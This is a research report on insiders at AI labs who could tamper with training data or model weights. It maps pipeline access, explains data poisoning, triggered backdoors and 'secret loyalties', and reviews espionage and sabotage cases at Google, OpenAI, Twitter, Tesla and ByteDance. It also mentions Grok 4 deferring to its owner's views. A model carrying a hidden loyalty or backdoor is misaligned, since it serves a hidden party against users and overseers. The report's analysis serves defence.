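# Insiders at AI labs who could alter training data or model weights

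## What can an AI lab employee reach, and what would tampering mean?

To train a large language model, a company runs it over vast amounts of text. After each batch, a program adjusts the model's weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The few companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Government agencies and businesses now rely on these models for software, analysis and policy research, so a foreign state has reason to want someone inside a lab. That person could steal a model or the know-how behind it, or change what a model learns so that everyone who later uses it gets something other than what the lab meant to build.

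The known cases at AI companies mostly involve theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, cites the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted in a US court of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Evidence that an employee could alter a model comes largely from experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupt their own models.

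### Insiders, recruited and planted

An insider is someone who misuses access an organisation has legitimately given them. The official US definitions collected in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) are all based on authorised access, whether to a building, a network or information, and one adds a "special understanding" of how the organisation works. Insiders can be contractors as well as employees. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic confirmed in April 2026 that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential that lets a program call a model. They then used models outside their assigned work, but took no weights and changed nothing.

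A recruited insider is an existing employee whom an outside party persuades, pays or coerces to act for it. For example, a data engineer might start altering files after an intelligence officer threatens the engineer's relatives abroad. A planted insider takes the job to act for someone else. *AI Security Priorities* describes people who obtain remote IT posts with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, sometimes using "laptop farms" to access company systems. Many insiders have no outside backer and act out of ideology or personal grievance.

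All three have an advantage over outsiders. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, notes that employees can reach training data or weights without the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need.

### From raw data to release

Read access lets a person open and copy a file, while write access lets them change it. Labs disclose little about who has which. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) pieced together a description of a generic frontier lab from public documents. It found descriptions of access controls but no named person or team that sets the access policy. There is a case for withholding some of this information. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues,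 2026) recommends that labs count the staff who can query a model, fine-tune it or reach its weights, but send the details to regulators in confidence because a malicious insider could use them. Outsiders therefore have to infer who has which kind of access from the work each job involves, and the answer will differ between labs.

Training starts with collecting data. According to its answers in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic crawls the public internet, licenses data from third parties and generates new text with models. Data engineers write the crawlers and the filters, which are programs that remove duplicates, spam and unwanted material. Changing a filter alters the dataset even if nobody adds a document.

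Pre-training comes next and uses most of the data. The model works through trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), predicting each one from those before it, while the training code adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. A fairly small team chooses the mix of data, fixes the settings and starts the run, and infrastructure engineers maintain the code and machines. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. If hardware fails on the fortieth day, engineers can restart from the previous day's checkpoint and lose only a day's work.

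A freshly pre-trained model is good at continuing a text and poor at following a request. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually through three kinds of material:

- Supervised fine-tuning uses written examples of a request and a good answer, which the model learns to imitate.
- Preference data consists of alternative answers to the same request, with a judgement about which is better. The lab commonly uses these judgements to train a scoring model, and then trains the main model to score well.
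- Reinforcement learning environments are tasks that the model attempts, such as repairing a fault in a piece of software. A grader, which may be a set of automatic tests or another model, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Researchers design the training data, but other people write much of it. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms in the eleven months to April 2026. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate fixed answers, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them.

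Models also write much of the training data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists internal-only models that produce training data and generate preference scores for reinforcement learning. By August, SiliconANGLE reported, Anthropic's researchers were using an unreleased model called Model 2 to generate training data and write software. Whoever instructs such a model can indirectly alter everything it produces. Whoever edits the document that an AI grader uses to judge answers can likewise alter its judgments. The essay *Secretly loyal AIs* lists a model's "constitution", the lab's written statement of how the model should behave, as a possible point of entry.

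At the end of training, the lab picks one checkpoint as the final weights and copies it to the servers that answer users. Labs continue to post-train and update a model after its release, so even the "final" weights can change. Engineers at this stage also control the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

| Stage | Who can usually read | Who can usually write |
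|---|---|---|
| Collected and filtered text | Data staff and most researchers | Data engineers; for public web text, anyone who can publish a page |
| Pre-training code and settings | Most research engineers | Pre-training and infrastructure engineers |
| Checkpoints | Training, evaluation and interpretability researchers | The training program; engineers who run the jobs or administer the storage |
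| Supervised fine-tuning examples | Post-training researchers | The same researchers, contractors, and models that generate examples |
| Preference data | Post-training researchers | Contractors, models that score answers, and the staff who write their guidelines |
| Reinforcement learning environments and graders | Post-training and evaluation researchers | Research engineers, and AI coding agents working for them |
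| Final weights | A restricted group of engineers and researchers | Engineers who approve and publish a release |
| Deployed model and system prompt | Serving, product and safety staff | Serving and product engineers |

Labs guard the weights most closely. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to them, and it defines a "sophisticated insider" as one who has, or can request, access to systems that process weights. An earlier version of its policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, put every other insider under "basic" risk. This division makes sense for theft, since a person who cannot reach the weights cannot copy them. It fits tampering less well, because people almost always change a model through its training data and code rather than by editing the weights directly. An employee who only writes fine-tuning examples,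 without access to the weights, would fall under "basic" risk even though those examples help determine the weights.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) observe in *AI Integrity* that executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, while junior researchers and engineers handle the pipelines, datasets and weights every day and attract less notice. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives a rough guess of about 25 people and officials whom a corrupted model might be made to serve, rising to between 500 and 2,000 when it includes every technical insider at the frontier labs with access to training infrastructure. The essay doesn't show how it reached either number.

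AI agents now also have some of this access. In the generic lab that Carlucci and colleagues describe, agents can write to the company's code and infrastructure, and potentially to their own training pipelines, although a human usually reviews agent-written code before it is added. An employee can therefore reach whatever the agents they direct can reach.

### Theft copies, tampering changes

Information security uses the terms confidentiality and integrity to distinguish stealing a model from altering one. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. An engineer who copies the weights to a foreign server breaches it, even though the lab's own copy is unchanged. Integrity means that nobody has changed data, code or weights without authorisation. An engineer can breach it without taking anything out of the lab, for example by secretly adding examples to a fine-tuning set.

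Theft and tampering leave different traces. A frontier model's weights run to several terabytes, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems so that copying that much takes longer and is easier to detect. Changing a dataset produces no such outbound traffic. Theft harms the lab and possibly anyone the thief uses the model against, while tampering affects customers, who continue to trust the product. There is little public record of either act involving weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

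Tampering with a model also differs from tampering with ordinary software, where a malicious change is an instruction in the code and a reviewer can in principle find the line. A model learns its behaviour from patterns across its training data, so the effect of a bad example is spread through the weights and a reviewer has no single line to find. Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case of poisoning by someone outside the lab. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

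### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering by what the attacker wants from the model. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation, or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve someone else. A saboteur wants the lab to fail, but a subverter needs it to succeed, because a corrupted model is useless to them if nobody uses it. Sabotage is often easier to detect, since lost ability tends to show up in benchmark scores, while subversion done well leaves those scores unchanged.

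Other sources use the word "sabotage" more broadly. Delaney and colleagues apply it to any corruption of a lab's internal research by a person or an AI model, including poisoned training data. Anthropic uses it for an AI model that tampers with the organisation around it. Banerjee and Aarne find it quite plausible that someone would plant bugs in training infrastructure to slow a lab down, but they leave this out of their analysis.

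Subversion comes in three grades, and the ordering follows how hard each would be to find.

The mildest form of tampering is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent lean towards the Chinese Communist Party's view whenever politics comes up. Because the bias is always present, an evaluator can expose it by asking enough political questions, though it is harder to agree on what a neutral answer would look like.

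Another form of tampering is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or situation, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a phrase, a random string or a set of circumstances. One of Banerjee and Aarne's examples is a coding model that writes sound software unless the context shows that the project belongs to the US government, in which case it introduces subtle weaknesses. A tester who never reproduces the trigger sees a normal model.

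The gravest kind of tampering would produce what Banerjee and Aarne call a sophisticated secret loyalty. The model pursues the attacker's interests across many kinds of situations, works out for itself when and how to act, and needs no specific trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for this but might gain them in the near future. They add that an attacker could use the same method to create a sophisticated loyalty as a simple backdoor. The result depends on the model's capability, so the same poisoned data might give a weak model a crude bias and lead a stronger one to form something closer to a plan.

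*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses a broader definition, under which a model is secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. For example, an employee could doctor a model's post-training data so that its advice favours one lab executive. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same work, sorts such models along two scales. The first runs from models that act on the loyalty only when given a password to models that check every conversation for a chance to help the principal. The second runs from models that perform a single fixed act, such as inserting one known vulnerability, to models that choose whatever action would help the principal most.

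Under this definition, a backdoor is also a secret loyalty if it serves someone in particular. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) accordingly places backdoors, narrow secret loyalties and full secret loyalties on one spectrum. This broader definition is more practical because the loyalties researchers have built are narrow.

The research agenda's definition also requires that someone caused the loyalty deliberately. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, Grok 4 was not secretly loyal under this definition, but its behavior gives a reasonable idea of how a secretly loyal model might look to outsiders.

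### Why post-training data mostly needs inside access

Banerjee and Aarne see training data as the main route to both sabotage and subversion, and who can tamper with it depends on the stage of training. Anyone can publish a page and wait for a lab's crawler to collect it for pre-training. But an outsider cannot control whether the page passes filtering, is selected by the lab, or changes the model in the intended way. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray" and doubt that such a blunt method could instil a sophisticated loyalty.

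Post-training data comes mostly from private sources and sits on the lab's own systems, so changing it generally requires access to those systems. Someone with that access may also be able to study how the lab screens its data. Banerjee and Aarne also think it likely that labs vet post-training data less strictly, because labs have learned to expect poisoned data from the open internet rather than from colleagues, but they give no measurements to support this.

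One exception is that some labs learn from users' ratings of answers, so a group of outsiders could in theory shift a model gradually by repeatedly rewarding the wrong answers. The contractors who supply human feedback are a larger complication. They count as insiders under any definition based on authorised access, yet a vendor hires them and the lab may never meet them. Anthropic has acknowledged, in a footnote reported by The Next Web, that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got hired at one of its vendors. Such a contractor contributes only a small share of the data and would not normally see the filters, so the position is far less useful to an attacker than a post-training researcher's, though much easier to get.

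## How have employees been recruited or placed inside technology companies?

Court records are the most detailed source on how employees come to act for outsiders, because prosecutors have to lay out the dates, payments and messages. Two of the five cases described here arose at companies that build frontier models, Google and OpenAI. The others involved Twitter, Tesla and the hundreds of firms that unknowingly hired North Korean IT workers. Prosecutors have not accused anyone in these cases of altering a model.

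### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs the supercomputing data centres where Google trains its AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job included writing code to make graphics processing units (GPUs), a common kind of AI chip, run efficiently. Google authorised him to read confidential material on the hardware, the software and the models they supported.

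Ding began copying files on 21 May 2022 and continued on and off for almost a year. Google had a data loss prevention system, which monitors and logs certain transfers out of the company's network. Ding copied the contents of files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors alleged that this got him past the system, according to a March 2024 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The government's final count was 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade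 secrets. Those 105 described Google's custom AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. None of the seven categories of trade secret in the charges concerned model weights.

Bloomberg Government reports that Ding started looking for work in China in May 2022, the same month as the first uploads. On 13 June the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young machine-learning company, emailed him about an offer to become its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and stock. It isn't clear which of them contacted the other first. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to March 2023 and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. MiraclePlus, a startup incubator, later agreed to invest for a 7% stake.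 In November 2023 he circulated a Zhisuan document that cited experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He didn't tell Google about either company.

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the thousand or so files he had taken earlier. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning his badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China.

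Google's logs had held a record of the copying for up to nineteen months, but the company looked for it only after it had another reason to suspect Ding. Google also had a system that compared badge scans with the location of network logins to spot employees who seemed to be in two places at once, but it discovered the false scans by going back to the video. Ding's lawyers argued that because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, Google had not taken reasonable measures to keep them secret, which the legal definition of a trade secret requires. The jury rejected the argument.

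Ding's March 2024 indictment contained four counts of trade-secret theft. A superseding indictment in February 2025 raised the total to fourteen, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category of secret. Economic espionage is trade-secret theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or a body that government controls. Before the trial, Ding argued that the charge could not apply because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, ruling that the statute requires neither, Courthouse News reported.

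On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Much of the evidence on intent came from Ding's sales material. He had quoted Chinese industrial policy to investors, and late in 2023 he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, which offers pay and other support to people who bring expertise to China. He promised in his application to help the country reach an international level in computing infrastructure.

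On 20 August 2026, less than seven months after Ding was convicted, Chhabria acquitted him on all seven espionage counts, though the seven theft convictions stand. He ruled that the evidence did not establish that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge had explained at a hearing in June that Ding finished uploading in spring 2023, while the evidence that he meant to work with state bodies dated from September and October. Prosecutors replied that he had downloaded the same files to his own computer in December, as part of one continuing scheme. Chhabria answered that they had never put that theory to the jury. In the acquittal he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal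 After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Its memorandum relied on the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product, according to *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (MLex, 2026).

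The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated, according to the Associated Press story *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), carried by ABC News, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities tied to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft and MiraclePlus had supported it with money or in other ways, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

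According to the court record, a private company offered Ding a job, he later started a venture to rival his employer's technology, and he turned to the state late, as a possible customer and patron. No intelligence officer appears in the record, which supports a narrower claim than Chinese state espionage, the label often given to his case. A talent plan doesn't need a recruiter, because a government can publish the terms and wait for people with access to apply.

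### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He worked on a product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The company concluded that it had been there for about two days.

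The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) links Alfozan to the recording device. Security cameras had recorded him on several earlier dates near the meeting room, which executives often used to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. He was not authorized to enter the room or join meetings there. The authorities arrested him on 9 October.

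Prosecutors have charged him only with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications. They have not charged him with espionage or theft of trade secrets, and he is presumed innocent. OpenAI reported no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights. The FBI's director spoke of counterintelligence priorities and the Director of National Intelligence spoke of foreign threats, which were more dramatic descriptions than the charge itself.

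The suggestion that a foreign state was involved comes mainly from the argument over bail. Prosecutors alleged that Alfozan frequently messaged an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family on WhatsApp throughout 2025 and 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, says the royal was allegedly trying to bring him home for a job on a planned AI initiative. In May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Prosecutors also said that the Saudi consulate had offered to work with a bail bonds firm to help pay for his release, and that the Saudi government had bought his wife and infant son a ticket home within days of his arrest. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI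 case* (2026) reported that Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail on 19 October, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court.

Five weeks later, on 24 November, Tse changed course and allowed Alfozan's release with an ankle monitor on a $1 million bond. Alfozan is to pay half, and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan's lawyer had quoted prosecutors in a new motion as admitting that they had found no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*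 reports that the judge questioned the evidence of spying for the Saudi government.

The messages described in court concern a job in Saudi Arabia. Governments with AI ambitions routinely try to hire engineers from American labs, so the messages don't prove that anyone told Alfozan to record a meeting. Such a request may begin with a job approach, though, and the investigation continues. For now, this report classifies the case as a suspected insider case and leaves open whether anyone recruited Alfozan.

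### Saudi recruits at Twitter

Saudi Arabia's earlier operation at Twitter followed the classic pattern much more closely, in which an official picks out an employee, offers gifts and asks for a favour. In 2014 Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa, so his job involved contact with Saudi officials. In London that December he met Bader al-Asaker, an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. Al-Asaker gave him a luxury watch. Abouammo then looked up the contact details behind an anonymous account that was attacking the royal family, and two payments of $100,000 arrived in a relative's bank account in Lebanon.

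Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep the site running, had wider access. An intermediary with a marketing business introduced him to al-Asaker's circle, and in May 2015 he flew to Washington to meet al-Asaker. Within about a week of his return he began opening user records, which his system permissions allowed but his job did not require. Over the next six months he looked up more than 6,000 accounts, including some that Saudi police had asked Twitter about. The records held email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can help identify and locate a person.

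Twitter's own monitoring does not seem to have alerted the company. The New York Times later reported that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about Alzabarah. Managers confronted him in December 2015, took his laptop and escorted him out of the building. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial. Abouammo had left Twitter before the confrontation. When FBI agents questioned him at his home in Seattle in 2018, he forged an invoice for consulting work to explain the money and gave it to them.

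In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, conspiracy, money laundering and falsifying a record, but acquitted him of several fraud counts. He received a sentence of three and a half years. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) reprints the trial judge's December 2022 refusal to overturn the verdict and the appeal court's December 2024 decision, which upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing. Abouammo then asked the Supreme Court whether prosecutors could try the forged-invoice charge in San Francisco when he had made the invoice in Seattle. He did not challenge the finding that he had worked for a foreign government.

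Abouammo's case is the only one of the five in which a jury found that an employee acted for a state and an appeal court agreed. Prosecutors presented evidence of a named official, a watch and bank transfers. They could also use a law that covers acting under a foreign government's direction, so they did not have to prove that a theft was meant to benefit a foreign government, as prosecutors had to in Ding's case.

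### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea places IT workers in companies by having them apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed American identities. Many of these workers are based in China and Russia. An accomplice in the United States receives the company laptop and keeps it switched on, often in a room full of other laptops that investigators call a laptop farm. The worker connects to the laptop from abroad, so the employer sees a connection that seems to come from an American home.

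The largest scheme to place North Korean workers in US companies that had reached sentencing by mid-2025 ran through Christina Chapman's house in Arizona. According to the Justice Department, she helped workers get jobs at 309 US businesses, including a Silicon Valley technology company and an aerospace manufacturer, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. That November the department announced guilty pleas from five more people who had helped such workers, affecting 136 US companies. The security firm CrowdStrike counted more than 320 cases of this kind in the year to mid-2025, more than triple the previous year's count. Amazon said in December 2025 that it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. These totals overlap and count different things, so they cannot be added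 together.

Some of the employers worked on AI. The Justice Department reported in June 2025 that participants in one scheme had accessed export-controlled technical data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A year earlier, KnowBe4, a security-training company, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant passed four video interviews, and passed a background check because the identity belonged to a real American. Security software detected malware on the laptop KnowBe4 sent almost at once, and the company shut off access before the new hire reached any of its data.

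Most of these workers want wages, which US officials say help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes. They have reason to do the job adequately and avoid attention so that they keep their salaries. Some have also stolen cryptocurrency, or copied source code and demanded money for it after losing their jobs. AI has made the impersonation easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives, including some who apparently could not write basic code without help, were using its Claude models to pass coding interviews and then do much of the daily work.

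State direction is less disputed here than in the other cases, though the evidence for it is of a different kind. The US government attributes the programme to North Korea on the basis of intelligence, seized devices and the flow of money, and American accomplices have pleaded guilty to helping. Most of the workers are abroad and out of reach, and few have had to answer the evidence in court. Of the five cases, this is the only one with clearly planted insiders and the only one in which the method has worked at hundreds of companies.

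### A million-dollar offer at Tesla

In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, messaged a Russian-speaking employee at Tesla's Nevada factory on WhatsApp to say he was coming to visit. He spent several days socialising with the employee and some friends, including on a trip to Lake Tahoe, and paid for most of it. He then proposed what he called a "special project". The employee would put malware on Tesla's network, Kriuchkov's associates would use it to copy company data, and Tesla would have to pay to stop them publishing it. He first offered the employee $500,000, then raised it to $1 million.

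According to the FBI's complaint, he tried to reassure the employee by saying that the group had done this at other companies, and that one of the insiders it had paid still worked for the same employer three and a half years later. He also said the group could make the attack look like the work of a colleague the employee wanted to teach a lesson. These were a recruiter's boasts and may have been untrue. But if his account of the long-serving insider was accurate, that employer never noticed the recruitment.

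The employee reported the approach to Tesla, which called the FBI, and then met Kriuchkov again while agents listened. The agents arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles that August. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to damage a protected computer, and in May 2021 a judge sentenced him to the ten months he had already served. Prosecutors described a criminal extortion scheme and did not allege that the Russian government was behind it. The plan failed because the employee turned down the money and told Tesla before there was anything for a security system to detect.

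### Reading files and changing them

Ding needed only read access, but his job also let him write software for the data centres where Google trains its models. He kept the job for about eighteen months after Rongshu's offer without telling Google about his Chinese interests. Prosecutors have not suggested that he altered anything. His case shows that someone with a hidden foreign commitment could keep working on a leading AI company's training infrastructure for a year and a half, but it does not show whether his colleagues would have caught a harmful change to the code.

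Set side by side, the cases differ in what each person did with the access and in what else the position might have allowed.

| Case | Access the person used, or was asked to use | What the job might have let the person change | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Reading design documents | Software that runs the training data centres | An upload from China, then news of an investor pitch |
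| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Getting into a meeting room | Probably product code; his permissions are not public | Staff found the recorder |
| Abouammo, Twitter | Reading user records | Very little | Payments and a forged invoice |
| Alzabarah, Twitter | Reading user records | Systems that kept the site running | Reportedly, a tip from intelligence officials |
| North Korean workers | Ordinary developer accounts | Whatever code the employer assigned them | Malware alerts, identity checks and raids on laptop farms |
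| Tesla employee | Installing malware | The factory's network | The employee reported the offer |

Several of these clues, such as the upload to a personal account and the recorder behind the television, exist only because somebody was taking information out, so they would not help to catch tampering. Others, such as a hidden second job, a colleague scanning someone else's badge, a meeting with a foreign official or an offer of money, could each expose a person who meant to change a model just as well as one who meant to copy its design. The Tesla case is encouraging because the employee's report stopped the plan before anyone had touched a computer.

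The recruiters' aims give less reason to fear tampering. The outsiders in these cases wanted chip designs, the identities of dissidents, wages or a ransom. Only Kriuchkov is known to have tried to pay an employee to change a company's systems, and the purpose of the change was to steal data. ByteDance accused an intern of interfering with its model training in 2024, which is closer to tampering, but the company did not blame an outside party. No public case involves both a foreign state and an altered model.

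The lack of prosecutions for tampering with a model is weak evidence that no insider has done it. Prosecutors can only charge people who get caught, and a successful change to a model might look like an ordinary quirk of training. But there would also be no prosecutions if no one had tampered with a model, so the lack of them isn't evidence of hidden cases either.

A lab that found a change might still struggle to identify whom the employee had made it for. In Abouammo's case, the payments could be traced to a named official, but there would be no payments to trace if an employee acted out of conviction or because someone had threatened a relative abroad.

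## Has an insider ever altered a model or a comparable system?

Insiders have disrupted AI training runs at ByteDance and rewritten a chatbot's instructions at xAI. These are the only two known AI cases. Neither involved a known outside backer or produced a model with a hidden trigger. No public case shows a foreign state directing an insider to alter a frontier model's training data or weights. Two cases involving older kinds of software more closely resemble a backdoored model. A lottery programmer in Iowa and an unidentified contributor to a Linux tool each hid code that took effect only under particular conditions.

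### The intern at ByteDance

Tian Keyu, a graduate student at Peking University, interned for three years on an image-generation research team at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024. In October, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted malicious code that affected 8,000 GPUs and cost the company at least $10 million. ByteDance confirmed that an intern had interfered with training for a research project, but called those figures "seriously exaggerated" (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). The company said the interference had not affected its online services, commercial projects or large models.

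In an internal notice of 5 November, ByteDance accused Tian of tampering with code in June and July 2024 to disrupt his team's training runs, because he was unhappy with how the team shared out resources. Xu (2024) reported in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* that a Beijing court accepted the company's lawsuit on 25 November. ByteDance wanted 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh, writing for Reuters, said the suit was about an attack on the training of large language models, which doesn't fit ByteDance's statement that its large models were unaffected. Later accounts from both sides concern systems that generate images and video.

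Tian repeatedly denied involvement in 2024, which TechNode gives as the reason ByteDance sued. In messages attributed to him that circulated that October, he claimed that someone else had altered the code after he left and then blamed him, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026).

He gave a different account on a podcast on 12 October 2026. He said a newer intern had been taking over colleagues' computing time and shutting down their programs, and the team's leader had done nothing about it. Tian said he had ChatGPT write a program that froze or stopped that intern's jobs, and used it about five times over roughly ten days. He said he had never touched anyone else's experiments or been short of GPUs. He also rejected the word "poisoning" and denied having blamed another person. Bloomberg had interviewed him shortly before, and he called what he did a "vigilante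 act", according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's story.

Former colleagues published a reply of more than 10,000 Chinese characters within 13 hours. 虎嗅网 counted five people who vouched for it by name. 凤凰网科技 counted three in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), and found from their public profiles that two were joint first authors on one of the affected projects.

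The colleagues allege that Tian sabotaged projects from March to July 2024. The first target was allegedly a small image-generation project that relied on a shared copy of an existing text-encoding model. Tian allegedly added random noise to that copy's weights. The project trained badly until its author downloaded a fresh copy, and nobody suspected sabotage at the time. From April, Tian allegedly targeted Goku, a larger video-generation project that was drawing GPUs towards it. The colleagues say Tian altered the training software on the shared machines so that the failures looked like random faults. At worst, runs broke down every two or three hours, and engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked shifts around the clock to find the cause. Tian allegedly attended the meetings about the failures.

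By their account, the search ended by chance. On 30 July, someone checking a failed run noticed unfamiliar code changes on one machine. The machine's login records showed only its owner and Tian. The next day, a colleague found scripts in Tian's personal folder that seemed designed to break training.

The colleagues also say that Tian was in charge of a text-to-image model that trained on more than a thousand GPUs, and that colleagues tried out what they took to be its latest version every day. They now allege that it was PixArt, an openly available model built by others, and that the team realised this only after he had gone. Neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网科技 published its comparison.

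The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract, but rejected the company's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he also forfeited all his pay. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' pay plus the company's legal costs, and calls it fair. ByteDance has appealed, and 凤凰网科技 reported in October 2026 that the second hearing was still under way.

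Both sides now agree that an intern used a program to interfere with a colleague's training jobs. They disagree about almost everything else, and the breach-of-contract award doesn't settle whether the interference lasted ten days or five months. The colleagues' account is more specific than Tian's and refers to login records and code, though no court has ruled on it. If it is accurate, this is the closest case on public record to an insider altering a model's weights. Even by that account, the weights belonged to a borrowed component, and the damage was easy to repair because a clean original was available to download. A lab whose own model had been altered would have no outside copy to restore it from.

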